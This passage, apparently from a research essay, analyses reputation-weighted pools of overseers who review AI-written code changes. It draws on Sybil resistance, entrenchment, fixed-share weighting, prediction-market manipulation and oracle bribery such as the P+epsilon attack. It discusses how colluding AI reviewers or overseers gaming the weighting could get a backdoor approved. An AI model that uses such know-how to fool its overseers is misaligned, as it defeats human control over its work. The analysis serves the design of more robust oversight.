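The number of interactions required can be impractically large when most participants are dishonest. In one of his examples, members of a community can do one another favours. If a share $\alpha$ of them is honest, the average honest member gains an amount proportional to $\alpha k$ and loses at most an amount of the order of $k^{2/3}/\alpha$. The guaranteed gain outweighs the loss only when $k$ is larger than about $1/\alpha^6$, again ignoring constant factors. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the community, but if the honest share falls from a half to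 a tenth, each member needs over 15,000 times as many interactions.

The 2014 version also assumes that honest users follow the protocol, but doesn't prove that doing so is in their interest. So an overseer who wants more influence might have a reason to deviate from it.

| | Influence Limiter | DSybil | Christiano's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on fake accounts | $n$ in total | $M$ votes on any one item | No fixed limit, but each adds to the cost |
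| Source of the right answer | The user's later rating | The user's report after trying an item | The gains and losses of honest users |
| Honest help assumed | None for the limit on damage | A few guides who cover many of the good items | A group of users who follow the protocol |
| Guarantee | Total immediate damage of at most $c$ | Bad recommendations of the order of $D \log M$ | A loss of the order of $k^{2/3}$ per dishonest user |

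All three systems depend on somebody honest finding out whether a decision was right. Film-goers and shoppers find out by using what they chose. A user of a program may never notice that it stores passwords in a readable file, so these guarantees apply to an oversight pool only if audits provide the same information.

### Making accounts cost something

These guarantees all weaken as the number of fake accounts rises, so a pool also needs a way to limit that number. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) reviews the main results on this problem, including John Douceur's result that a system can't prevent fake identities without a central authority that vouches for people, except under unrealistic assumptions.

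Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that if reputation scores depend only on the pattern of ratings between accounts, they cannot stop people from gaining by opening extra accounts. An attacker can copy the whole network with fake accounts that rate one another exactly as the real ones do. The copy of the most trusted account then gets the same score as the original. Some systems can withstand this attack if they treat certain accounts differently from the start, for example by letting trust spread only from a few chosen by the operator.

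Another approach limits fake accounts by using friendships on a social network, because an attacker can create accounts easily but has to persuade real people to connect with them. Yu and colleagues show why this isn't enough when few people vote. Suppose everyone has ten connections and the attacker takes over 0.1% of the honest accounts. Even the best defence of this kind may admit one fake account for each connection those accounts have, so the fake accounts could equal 1% of the honest accounts. If only 1% of honest users vote on a typical item, the attacker can cast as many votes as they do.

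DSybil instead limits fake accounts by requiring computing time. When an item attracts an extreme number of votes, every account that voted must solve a one-minute puzzle each week. An attacker would then need about a million hijacked computers to cast ten billion votes. This light defence is enough because DSybil's losses grow very slowly with the number of fake votes, whereas the same number of accounts would cause ruinous losses under Christiano's system.

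A company that employs its own reviewers can vouch for them, which keeps out fake accounts. But real reviewers can still collude, and several AI reviewers may be copies of one model. An open platform needs another way to make accounts expensive or difficult to open. Prost argues that limits on how often an account can vote, and penalties larger than the rewards, work only if accounts are expensive or difficult to open. Otherwise, the owner can escape both by opening another one.

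Prost's own design, MagMell, is a reputation system for scientific publishing in which existing members vouch for new accounts by staking some of their own reputation. It also calculates several measures of merit and ranks each account by its lowest one, so raising a single measure doesn't help. Nobody has built the system yet, but in simulations, networks of fake accounts and groups of colluders lost rank once they went beyond small-scale manipulation. The ranking of honest accounts also became less accurate, because one low measure can hold back a good researcher.

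Members can stake reputation on a claim that a paper is wrong, but in the simulations the system rarely settled such claims because the necessary evidence was seldom available. A critic who is right may therefore wait a long time for credit or never receive it.

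## Do early leaders become entrenched?

An overseer becomes entrenched if it keeps a high weight that its judgement no longer deserves. Any of these three causes is enough:

- A long good record outweighs recent mistakes, so a lead erodes slowly.
- The pool gives work only to overseers it already trusts, so nobody else can build a record.
- Leaders help decide the consensus that the pool uses to score them.

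A lasting lead can be deserved. If one overseer errs on 5% of changes and another on 20%, year after year, the better one should keep its lead for as long as that remains true. To detect entrenchment, the pool therefore has to compare overseers' weights with recent audits, because the weights alone don't show whether a lead is still deserved.

### Leads that erode slowly

Suppose overseers A and B have judged the same 200 audited changes. A got 10 wrong (5%) and B got 40 wrong (20%). The AI agent then switches to a programming language that B knows well and A doesn't. From then on, A gets 40% of changes wrong and B gets 5% wrong.

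The pool cuts an overseer's weight by a fixed fraction for each mistake, so A and B have equal weights when they have made equally many mistakes. B starts 30 mistakes behind and gains 0.35 per audited item on average. The number of items it needs to draw level is:

$$\frac{40-10}{0.40-0.05} \approx 86$$

If the pool audits 5% of changes, that takes about 1,700 decisions. A pool that follows A throughout this period makes about 600 more wrong decisions than one that follows B.

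Changing the learning rate doesn't shorten the delay. With a rate of 0.2, A starts with about 800 times B's weight, and with a rate of 0.05 it starts with less than five times as much. B needs 86 items to catch up in both cases, because the catch-up point depends only on how many mistakes each has made. Any rule that uses only lifetime totals of right and wrong answers has the same delay. The delay grows with the length of A's good run. If the first period had lasted 2,000 audited items, B would need about 860 items to catch up.

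The guarantee for the weighted majority algorithm offers little protection here, because it compares the pool with the best single overseer over the whole record. By the time B catches up with A, each has made about 44 mistakes. A pool that always followed A has also made about 44, so it matches the best single overseer. But following A for the first 200 items and B afterwards would have produced only 14 mistakes. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) argues that a single fixed expert is often the wrong standard when the best expert changes over time.

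### Work that goes only to trusted overseers

So far, B has judged every audited item. Suppose instead that the pool sends each change only to the overseer with the highest measured accuracy. B's record then stays at 80%, however much B has improved. A judges every change until its own lifetime accuracy falls to 80%, which takes 150 audited items, or 3,000 decisions.

Giving new accounts a low starting reputation, such as 0.10, to deter cheats from returning under new accounts can also protect a bad leader from competition. If A keeps making mistakes on 40% of changes, its reputation never falls below about 0.60, so the pool never tries a newcomer who starts at 0.10.

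On Community Notes, early success brings further chances to succeed. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that when enough users ask for a note on a post, X notifies contributors with a high writing impact. They also cite research finding that first-time contributors are more likely to stay if the platform publishes their note. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), a study of more than 1.8 million notes, found that the top 10% of contributors wrote 58% of them. The advantages of early success may explain part of that concentration, but some people would write far more notes than others under any rules.

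Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, found clearer signs of closed leadership in 683 large wikis hosted by Wikia. Each time a wiki's number of contributors grew about 2.7-fold, its odds of adding a new administrator fell by 19%. As wikis grew, administrators also did more of the administrative work and reversed more edits by experienced contributors. On average, a small group present from the beginning came to monopolise formal authority. However, a mature wiki may need fewer new administrators, and the study didn't test whether the early ones had become worse at the job.

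### Leaders who help set the consensus

A's lead erodes slowly with audits, but it may never erode with consensus scoring. If A holds more than half the weight, its report always becomes the pool's decision, so the pool always scores A as correct. After the language switch, A and B disagree on about 41% of changes, assuming they err independently. B loses reputation each time they disagree, so it falls further behind even though it makes one-eighth as many mistakes as A.

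A leader can benefit without holding a majority. Suppose A has 35% of the weight and six other overseers share the rest equally. When A makes a mistake, the pool scores it as correct if at least two of the six make the same mistake. If each of them independently errs 20% of the time, this happens for 34% of A's mistakes. With equal weights, at least three of the six would have to agree with A, which happens for only 10% of its mistakes.

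### Concentration among Community Notes raters

Community Notes uses a rater's helpfulness score only to determine whether their ratings count in the second round of scoring. To qualify for that round, raters also need at least ten ratings, and those who write notes need at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one. Raters who qualify gain influence mainly by rating more notes.

Rating activity on Community Notes is very uneven. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings made by 1.3 million people between 2021 and 2025. About 20% of the raters supplied 80% of the ratings. The Gini coefficient of rating activity was 0.78, on a scale where 0 means everyone rates equally often and values near 1 mean one person does almost all the rating. It was 0.69 in 2021 and stayed close to 0.8 from 2022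 onwards. The most active raters were also more politically polarised than the rest.

Nudo and colleagues then reran X's published algorithm without the most active raters. When they removed ten people, 4,587 of the 152,565 publicly visible notes (about 3%) lost their Helpful status, and another 7,768 notes lost their Not Helpful status. When they removed 10,000 people, 69% of the notes rated Not Helpful in either run had that status in both. The paper describes these 10,000 people as about 0.007% of raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is about 0.8%.

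A few people clearly have a large effect on what X displays. But the study measures influence by activity, not by reputation weight, and a steady Gini coefficient doesn't show that the same people stay at the top. The rerun also allowed every note to change status, whereas X normally stops rescoring notes after two weeks. Nudo and colleagues don't report a comparison in which they remove the same number of ratings at random, so some of the changes may occur because notes near the threshold have fewer ratings.

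Early agreement about a note is often temporary. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes (13,202 of 43,782) later lost their Helpful status. In the four hours after a note appeared, raters whose past ratings resembled those of its writer became more supportive, while raters with opposing histories became more negative. The opposing raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the eight hours around the note's appearance, but excluding their later ratings substantially raised the estimated helpfulness of the notes that had disappeared.

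Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarised rating explains the disappearances better than poor note quality does. Their rerun does not establish this, because removing mostly negative ratings raises a note's estimate whether or not the criticism was fair. The result still matters for consensus scoring because late ratings can change the note status used to score early raters, usually without affecting the late raters' own scores.

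### Delegated votes in LiquidFeedback

People who hold a lot of influence don't always use it. Germany's Pirate Party let members delegate their votes to one another on an online voting platform called LiquidFeedback. A delegate cast all the votes they had received along with their own, and could pass them on to someone else. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) studied 499,009 votes on the platform between 2010 and 2013.

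Only 38 voters ever held more than 100 delegations, and the distribution of delegations became more unequal over time. Yet 84.9% of the results would have been the same without any delegations. On average, powerful delegates reversed the result in only about a third of the votes where they could have, compared with about half if they had voted at random. Delegates with many votes also sided with the majority more often than ordinary voters did.

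Kling and colleagues suggest three reasons for the powerful delegates' restraint: members chose their delegates responsibly, every vote was public, and members could take their votes back at any time. They warn that this restraint may not last. The figures don't show how much of it was deliberate, because a delegate who agrees with most members has no reason to reverse a result. Despite the restraint, many members stopped using the system after a debate about whether the most powerful delegates made it undemocratic.

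An oversight pool usually lacks the strongest of these checks, because the other overseers can't withdraw the leader's weight when they lose confidence in the leader. Only the scoring rule can reduce that weight. LiquidFeedback's delegates didn't earn their power through measured accuracy, so the study can't show whether accurate overseers would use their power as sparingly.

### Discounting old records

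The most direct way to prevent entrenchment is to make old mistakes count less. With a 2% discount, for example, the pool multiplies every overseer's count of past mistakes by 0.98 before adding the result of each new audit, then calculates weights from the discounted counts. The table shows the effect for A and B.

| Discount per audited item | Audited items until B draws level | Decisions, with 5% audited | Typical long-run error in measuring an accuracy of 90% |
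|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 1,720 | Falls towards zero |
| 1% | 32 | 640 | 2.1 percentage points |
| 2% | 18 | 360 | 3.0 percentage points |
| 5% | 7 | 140 | 4.8 percentage points |

With a discount, the delay hardly depends on how long A's good run lasted, but the measurement of accuracy is noisier. With a 2% discount, a record is never more precise than one based on about 100 audited items, however many audits the pool carries out. If overseers' abilities are stable, the discount discards useful evidence.

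Forgetting also forgives betrayal. With the same discount, half of the penalty for approving a backdoor disappears after about 34 more audited items.

### Sharing weight after every item

Another remedy keeps every overseer within reach of the leader. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, studied pools in which different experts are best at different times. Their fixed-share method first updates the weights as usual. It then takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of everyone's weight and redistributes it. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, analyse, each of $n$ overseers receives an equal part:

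$$w_i^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,v_i + \frac{\alpha}{n}$$

Here $v_i$ is the overseer's share of the weight after the usual update. If $\alpha$ is 0, that share stays the same. If $\alpha$ is 1, all overseers get an equal vote after each item, regardless of past performance.

With two overseers and $\alpha=0.02$, neither can fall below 1% of the weight, so A can have at most 99 times B's weight. With a learning rate of 0.2, B catches up within about 60 audited items on average, however long A has led. B would need only about 14 in the example, because the repeated sharing keeps its weight at about 22% even while it is the worse overseer.

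Herbster and Warmuth prove a limit on how much worse the pool does than the best sequence of experts. If the best expert changes $k$ times over $T$ items, the limit on the additional loss is of the order of:

$$k\log n + k\log\frac{T}{k}$$

Because of the logarithms, adding overseers raises the limit on extra mistakes only a little, while each change of leader raises it much more. Suppose ten overseers judge 1,000 audited items, and the pool chooses its answers at random in proportion to weight. Under the bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, with the best settings, the pool is expected to make at most 34 more mistakes than the best single overseer. The limit rises to 98 when the pool is compared with the best sequence that changes overseer once, and to 159 with five changes.

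The best value of $\alpha$ depends on how often the leader changes, which a designer rarely knows in advance. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* gives a way to tune $\alpha$ automatically, but the method's memory use grows with the number of overseers times the number of items.

Sharing too much weight keeps good overseers from gaining enough influence. Suppose one overseer errs on 5% of items and nine others err on 20%. With $\alpha=0.02$ and a learning rate of 0.2, the best overseer's share settles at about half, whereas without sharing that overseer would eventually hold almost all the weight. Sharing may improve decisions if the other nine err independently, since their combined votes add useful information. If they all make the same mistakes, about half the weight goes to what is effectively one weaker judge.

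Hu's method uses an AI model to choose how much weight to redistribute after each item and who should receive it. In a pool of ten, if half of the redistributed weight goes to the overseer who turns out to be the next leader, the part of the limit that depends on the recipient falls from log 10 (2.3) to log 2 (0.7). The method had the lowest average regret in all seven kinds of changing environment Hu simulated, and also did best on household electricity use data. But Hu's theory and tests don't cover experts who try to influence the model. Overseers who want weight might learn which patterns of reports attract it.

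### Caps on weight

A cap limits the damage an entrenched leader can do, but it doesn't necessarily help others catch up sooner. If the pool caps only the weight used in each decision and keeps the full record, B still needs 86 audited items to draw level with A. To shorten the wait, the pool has to cap the stored lead too. If A's stored weight can never exceed five times B's, B catches up after about 21 items with a learning rate of 0.2.

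Caps can reduce accuracy when one overseer is much better than the others. Suppose one overseer is right 99% of the time, four others are each right 70% of the time, and all err independently. The best rule lets the strong overseer decide alone. If the pool caps that overseer's weight at 30% and divides the rest equally among the others, its accuracy falls from 99% to 91.4%, the same as if each overseer had one vote.

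A designer may accept that loss to protect against a leader who later declines or turns dishonest. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) makes the related argument that, although powerful delegates in LiquidFeedback behaved responsibly, there is still a case for distributing power more evenly.

For Community Notes, Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting each rater's activity or giving less weight to extremely active raters. Since a fifth of raters supply four-fifths of the ratings, a strict limit would remove much of the information the system uses. It could also leave more notes undecided, and people could evade it by using additional accounts.

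### Random assignment

Discounts and caps don't help overseers who never receive any work. The pool has to reserve some changes for them, whatever their current weight. Suppose it sends 10% of changes to B and the rest to A, while A still errs on 5% and B on 20%. The pool's error rate rises from 5% to 6.5%. If 5% of changes are audited, the pool must handle about 20,000 changes before B has 100 audited judgements.

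B could instead judge every change alongside A without affecting the decision. B would collect 100 audited judgements after 2,000 decisions. The pool's accuracy wouldn't fall, but the reviewing work would double. Giving B only the changes that the pool plans to audit would add less work, but B would know that every item was a test.

Random assignment also stops overseers from choosing items that suit them. Nudo and colleagues found that Community Notes raters repeatedly judged notes on posts by the same authors. They estimated that a very active rater eventually covers about 430 different authors, compared with 970 when they shuffled the authors at random. An overseer that chooses familiar items can keep a good record without showing that it can judge anything else.

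Random assignment gives B a chance to gain weight only if B's correct answers are scored as correct. Under consensus scoring, A's mistakes would still become the accepted answers because A holds the majority. Even with fixed share and $\alpha=0.02$, B's weight would settle at about 10%, although B now makes far fewer mistakes than A.

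## Do prediction markets avoid these problems?

A prediction market also gives more influence to people who have been right before, but it does this through their wealth, so nobody has to calculate their reputations. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents works as a forecast that the event has a 60% chance of happening. Traders who forecast well make money, which lets them place larger bets and move later prices further.

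### How wealth becomes weight

Under one well-known betting strategy, a market price is exactly a reputation-weighted average, as Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show. The strategy, Kelly betting, makes a trader's wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. A trader who believes that an event has probability $p$, and can buy shares at a lower price $p_m$, stakes this fraction of their wealth:

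$$\frac{p-p_m}{1-p_m}$$

A trader who thinks the price is too high bets against the event, staking the fraction $(p_m-p)/p_m$.

Suppose two traders have $50 each, and one believes the event has an 80% chance while the other believes it has a 40% chance. At a price of 60 cents, the first trader stakes half her money, and her $25 buys about 41.7 shares. The second stakes a third of his money on the other side, where shares cost 40 cents, and his $16.67 also buys about 41.7 shares. The two sides match, so the market settles at 60 cents, which is the average of the two beliefs. In general, if $w_i$ is trader $i$'s share of all the wealth in the market, the price is:

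$$p_m = \sum_i w_i p_i$$

This is the formula for the pool's weighted average, with money in place of reputation.

| Trader's belief | Wealth before | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $50 | $66.67 | $25 |
| 40% | $50 | $33.33 | $75 |

If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by $p_i/p_m$. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If each trader's share of the wealth equals the probability that their forecasts are the right ones, the payout revises that probability correctly. If the two traders hold the same beliefs about the next event, its price will be 67%.

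The market therefore works like a pool that updates weights by the logarithmic score. A trader who is certain of an outcome stakes all their money on it, and loses all their influence if they are wrong.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a guarantee like the one for the weighted majority algorithm. The market's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any trader $i$ by at most $\ln(1/w_i)$, where $w_i$ is the trader's initial share of the wealth. For ten traders who start with equal wealth, the difference is at most about 2.3, however many events they bet on. As in the pool, the guarantee doesn't prevent entrenchment if the best trader changes over time.

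Cautious bettors often stake only part of the Kelly amount, which has the same effect as moving their belief towards the market price. In a simulation of 100 traders who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread. The price behaved as if each past result counted about 4% less with every new event. This is similar to the discount on old records that limits entrenchment in a pool.

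### What money changes

A newcomer to a market can buy influence instead of having to earn it as in a pool. Suppose a third trader joins the first two with $100 and wants the event to look unlikely. He bets as if its chance were 10%, and the price falls from 60% to 35%.

If the event's true chance is 60%, he loses about $27 on average to the two honest traders. He can repeat the trick for as long as he can bring in money from elsewhere, whereas an overseer that has lost its reputation can't bring in more from outside. But he gains nothing by opening fake accounts, because a hundred accounts with $1 each move the price exactly as far as one account with $100.

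The manipulator's losses also become profits for better-informed traders. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which other traders allow for the manipulator's average bias, so that bias has no effect on prices. The less certain they are about which price the manipulator wants, the more an informed trader can earn. This gives more people a reason to become informed, which can make the price more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

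This protection fails if the manipulator values the false price at more than $27, for example because it persuades a company to release a faulty product. It also depends on somebody settling the question correctly, since otherwise he loses no money.

### Do false bets wear off?

Early experiments were encouraging. In laboratory markets that Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter described in 2006, some traders earned extra money if the median price was high. These traders offered higher prices, but the others allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices remained as accurate as in markets without manipulators.

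Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied real election markets, starting with those on Wall Street between 1880 and 1944. They also placed their own bets on the 2000 presidential election in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small research exchange. They found that attempts at manipulation moved prices at first, but prices soon returned close to their earlier levels.

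The largest experiment reached a different conclusion. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) chose 817 markets on Manifold, where people bet with a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They placed bets that raised the price by 5 percentage points in the first group and lowered it by 5 points in the second, and they left the third alone. The bets contained no information, so in an efficient market the gap between the first two groups should have closed.

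| Time since the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months. Moving each market cost no more than about $2, because the experiment excluded any that would have cost more.

The effect persisted with real money. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi used bets averaging $15.72 to move prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars. The gap shrank over the following six days, but prices in the raised markets stayed higher every day.

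Part of the disagreement with earlier work comes from study size. Rhode and Strumpf made only 15 bets, in two related Iowa markets. News often moves an election price by several points, so such a small experiment could easily miss a lasting shift of 2 or 3 points. Across hundreds of unrelated markets, most of the effect of news averages out.

A presidential election market also attracts many traders, who can compare the price with opinion polls, while the average Manifold market in the experiment had 27 traders. Within the experiment, markets with more than the median number of traders undid 33% of the distortion in the first week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, undid 47%, compared with 23% for the others. These differences are only weakly significant, but they fit Rasooly and Rozzi's theory that traders who have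 no other estimate treat the price itself as evidence, so a false price changes what they believe and they have less reason to correct it.

A 5-point change may also have been too small to look suspicious. Large attacks like those in election markets are more obvious, which gives other traders a reason to bet against them.

The laboratory results depend on how much the manipulators can spend and what they want. Hanson, Oprea and Porter's manipulators could still profit from ordinary trading. In Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, well-funded manipulators who cared only about misleading observers were able to destroy the information in prices.

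A manipulator can do harm even without moving the price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, asked participants acting as managers to make decisions using a market. The managers relied too little on the price when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation also led to worse decisions, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### Who decides what happened?

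All these results assume that the market eventually pays the right side. The right side is usually easy to determine for a football match or an election. Other questions require someone to read the evidence and interpret the rules, and whoever does this decides which traders get the money.

Some platforms employ staff to settle questions. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, instead uses an outside system called UMA. Such systems are known as oracles, because they bring facts about the world into software that can't observe them. UMA works in stages:

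1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, typically $750.
2. If nobody objects within a set period, the answer stands.
3. Anyone who disagrees can challenge the answer by putting down an equal deposit.
4. If the dispute continues, people who hold UMA's digital tokens vote in secret, with votes in proportion to the tokens they have committed. An answer needs 65% to win.
5. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and those on the losing side lose some of their tokens.

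Most questions on Polymarket never reach a vote. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. Many disputes are also routine. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 3,323 past votes and found that 54% ended with a ruling that the answer had been proposed too early.

The fifth step is consensus scoring with money. The usual defence of it depends entirely on what voters expect of one another. It holds that the truth is a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If everyone can see that a team won, a voter's best guess is that the others will vote that it won.

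### A bribe that costs nothing

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to exploit this, which Buterin credits to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. Suppose the right answer is "no" and each voter earns $10 for voting with the majority. An attacker promises $11 to everyone who votes "yes", but only if "yes" loses.

| Voter's choice | Earnings if most others vote "no" | Earnings if most others vote "yes" |
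|---|---|---|
| Vote "no" | $10 | $0 |
| Vote "yes" without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| Vote "yes" with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, "yes" pays more in both columns, so a voter who cares only about money should vote "yes" even if convinced that the attack will fail. If everyone reasons this way, "yes" wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attack is named after the size of the bribe, the normal reward $P$ plus a small extra amount, epsilon.

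The attacker must convince voters that the money exists. With 1,000 voters, fewer than 500 can be on the losing side, so a reserve of about $5,500 is enough. One remedy is to require large deposits from voters and confiscate the minority's deposits when a vote is close. If each voter could lose $1,000, the attacker would need a reserve of about $500,000, although the attack would still cost nothing if it succeeded.

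Another proposal is to let each round of voting decide who deserved a reward in the previous round. Buterin points out that an attacker who paid to corrupt one round could influence all the earlier ones, because voters would expect the corrupted round to reward the wrong answer.

The attack works because the majority's answer determines who earns the $10. If an audit determined this instead, people who voted "yes" would never earn the $10, and the attacker would have to pay each of them more than that whether or not the attack succeeded. Winning the vote would then cost the attacker over $5,000. Audits make bribery expensive in an oversight pool for the same reason.

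Buterin acknowledges that systems with this weakness can survive in practice. Bitcoin, for example, has the same theoretical flaw because it rewards the people who maintain its records for agreeing with the majority. Such systems may survive because enough participants are honest, or expect others to be, that an attacker can't count on success.

### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Traders had traded about $7 million on it. No qualifying agreement existed, but somebody proposed "yes" as the outcome, a challenge led to a vote, and on 25 March the market paid out as if the deal had happened.

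Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes the outcome to one large token holder. According to press reports at the time, this holder cast about 25% of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to refund them.

A quarter of the votes is far below the 65% needed to win, so other voters must have supplied at least 40 percentage points. Digital Money Box's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a user called Tenadome, who denied that anyone had manipulated the vote. According to Tenadome, the large holders who vote in every dispute ignored Polymarket's clarification of the rules because they wanted their rewards and feared losing tokens. That would be strategic agreement instead of a takeover.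 The vote totals fit both explanations, and the large holder may have started a movement that others joined to avoid losing tokens.

Voting power in UMA is concentrated enough to make either explanation plausible. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, reports that the five largest accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top thirteen more than 65%, which is enough to decide the outcome if all thirteen vote the same way.

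Since August 2025, Polymarket has used a new version of the oracle that can restrict who may propose answers. When the restriction applies, it should reduce careless and premature proposals, which cause most disputes, but it also lets fewer people take part in proposing answers. The change doesn't affect who votes once a dispute begins, so the weakness that the minerals market exposed remains.

### How much is a false verdict worth?

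UMA's defenders argue that corrupting a vote would destroy confidence in the system and make the attackers' tokens less valuable. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to what an attacker can gain from a particular market. *SoK* adds that a fall in the token's price would make the next attack cheaper.

Liu and colleagues calculate how much money voters should have at risk. If a false verdict is worth $\pi$ to an attacker, and carrying the vote takes a share $\alpha$ of the committed tokens, those tokens should be worth at least:

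$$\frac{\pi}{\alpha}$$

For example, if an attacker could gain $6.5 million and needs 65% of the vote, voters should commit at least $10 million, so that the winning side has at least $6.5 million to lose. A voter can back several markets with the same tokens but can lose them only once, so the system also has to add up the amounts that all the markets require.

Liu and colleagues measured $\pi$ as the money still at stake in each market, and found 24 disputed markets, out of about 3,000, for which all of UMA's voters together held too little. These are the disputes where an attacker has the most to gain. Even in the other disputes, UMA doesn't take tokens from a majority that votes for a false answer, because the majority's answer counts as correct.

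The proposed remedy is a second level of review. Anyone who thinks a vote went wrong can put down a deposit and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the voters who supported the false answer lose their tokens, which are used to compensate the traders they harmed. In simulations based on past disputes, $120 in rewards was enough to attract the necessary voters in 99% of the markets that had enough backing, assuming that checking the evidence costs a voter about $1. The proof that cheating is unprofitable assumes that someone appeals every false verdict and that the reviewer is always right, so the vote's safety depends on this second review.

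### Questions without a right answer

Several disputes in 2026 were about what a market's question meant. In June, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled because traders couldn't agree on whether an interim agreement met the requirement for a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). In another market, traders disagreed about whether to count a Bitcoin sale that the company Strategy made before the deadline but disclosed only afterwards.

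In July, Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling questions can be manipulated. Disputes have continued, and in early December a question about the Bitcoin holdings of the currency's unknown inventor entered final review after challenges to two proposed "yes" answers (EconoTimes, *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*).

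Liu and colleagues exclude such ambiguous questions from their guarantee, because a system can't fairly punish people for a wrong answer when no right answer exists. Putting more money at risk doesn't help either, because it only increases how much people can lose by disagreeing with the reading the majority is likely to adopt.

Replacing the voters with AI models would remove the bribes, but some questions would still be ambiguous. In a 2025 test described in *SoK*, language models settled 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket questions correctly. They were right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84.3% of political ones, where the wording and the evidence are more often open to interpretation.

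### Betting on the quality of AI work

An organisation could replace its pool of code reviewers with a market on whether each change contains a serious flaw. It could audit a random 5% of changes, pay out the bets on those and refund the rest. Traders would neither gain nor lose on refunded bets, so they would still do best by betting on what they believe.

But the refunds would also protect manipulators. The trader who lost $27 on average by pushing a price from 60% to 35% would lose only about $1.40 per change if 95% of his bets were refunded, an amount that someone who wants a backdoor approved would easily pay.

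The organisation could try to settle more bets by waiting to see whether the software fails. But a change the market rejects never runs, so nobody finds out whether the rejection was a mistake. And many flaws, like the readable passwords in the log file, can go unnoticed for years.

Markets on code changes would also be small, with a few reviewers trading on each change and no outside forecast to compare with the price. On Manifold, false prices tended to last longest in markets like these.

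The system of challenges and appeals may be more useful to an oversight pool than the betting. Suppose any overseer can force an audit of an approved change by staking some of its reputation. It loses the stake if the audit finds nothing and earns a reward if the audit finds a flaw. An overseer who is 70% sure of a flaw should appeal whenever the reward is more than about 43% of the stake, however many colleagues it expects to approve the change. The three careful overseers who noticed the readable passwords would then have a reason to speak up, and the pool would use its audits on changes that an overseer is willing to stake reputation on challenging.

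An appeal still needs a competent auditor to make the final decision. If the auditor would recognise only 40% of such flaws, the overseer's chance of winning falls to 28%, and the reward has to be about 2.6 times the stake for the overseer to break even. There may be no auditor who can settle what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a future AI system, in which case the last stage becomes another vote.

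More questions can be settled if people agree in advance on what would count as a failure. This is difficult even for questions written specifically for betting. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications that Polymarket issued after it had published the rules.

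## What changes when the overseers are AI models?

In several research systems, language models judge one another's work, and judges with better reputations get more weight. These systems mostly calculate reputation without audited answers, so a high score may not mean a model judges well.

### Reputation won in duels

In the pool that Hahn and colleagues train, models earn their weight as judges by winning duels, in which the other models mark two competing answers out of 10. The results also serve as training data for the whole pool. Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA ALIGNMENT*, introduced the rule for updating reputations. With the settings that Hahn and colleagues use, a duel between models $i$ and $j$ changes the reputation of $i$ by:

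$$\frac{K}{20}\,(\bar s_i-\bar s_j)\,\tanh(\sigma_i)\,\max\left(|\Phi(z_i)-\Phi(z_j)|,\ 0.01\right)$$

- $\bar s_i-\bar s_j$ is the difference between the two answers' average marks, so the winner gains reputation and the loser loses it.
- $K$ sets the overall speed. It falls from 10 to 5 over a model's first 70 duels.
- $\sigma_i$ measures how much the model's reputation has varied in its last 20 updates. The function tanh turns this into a number between 0 and 1, so a model with a steady record moves slowly.
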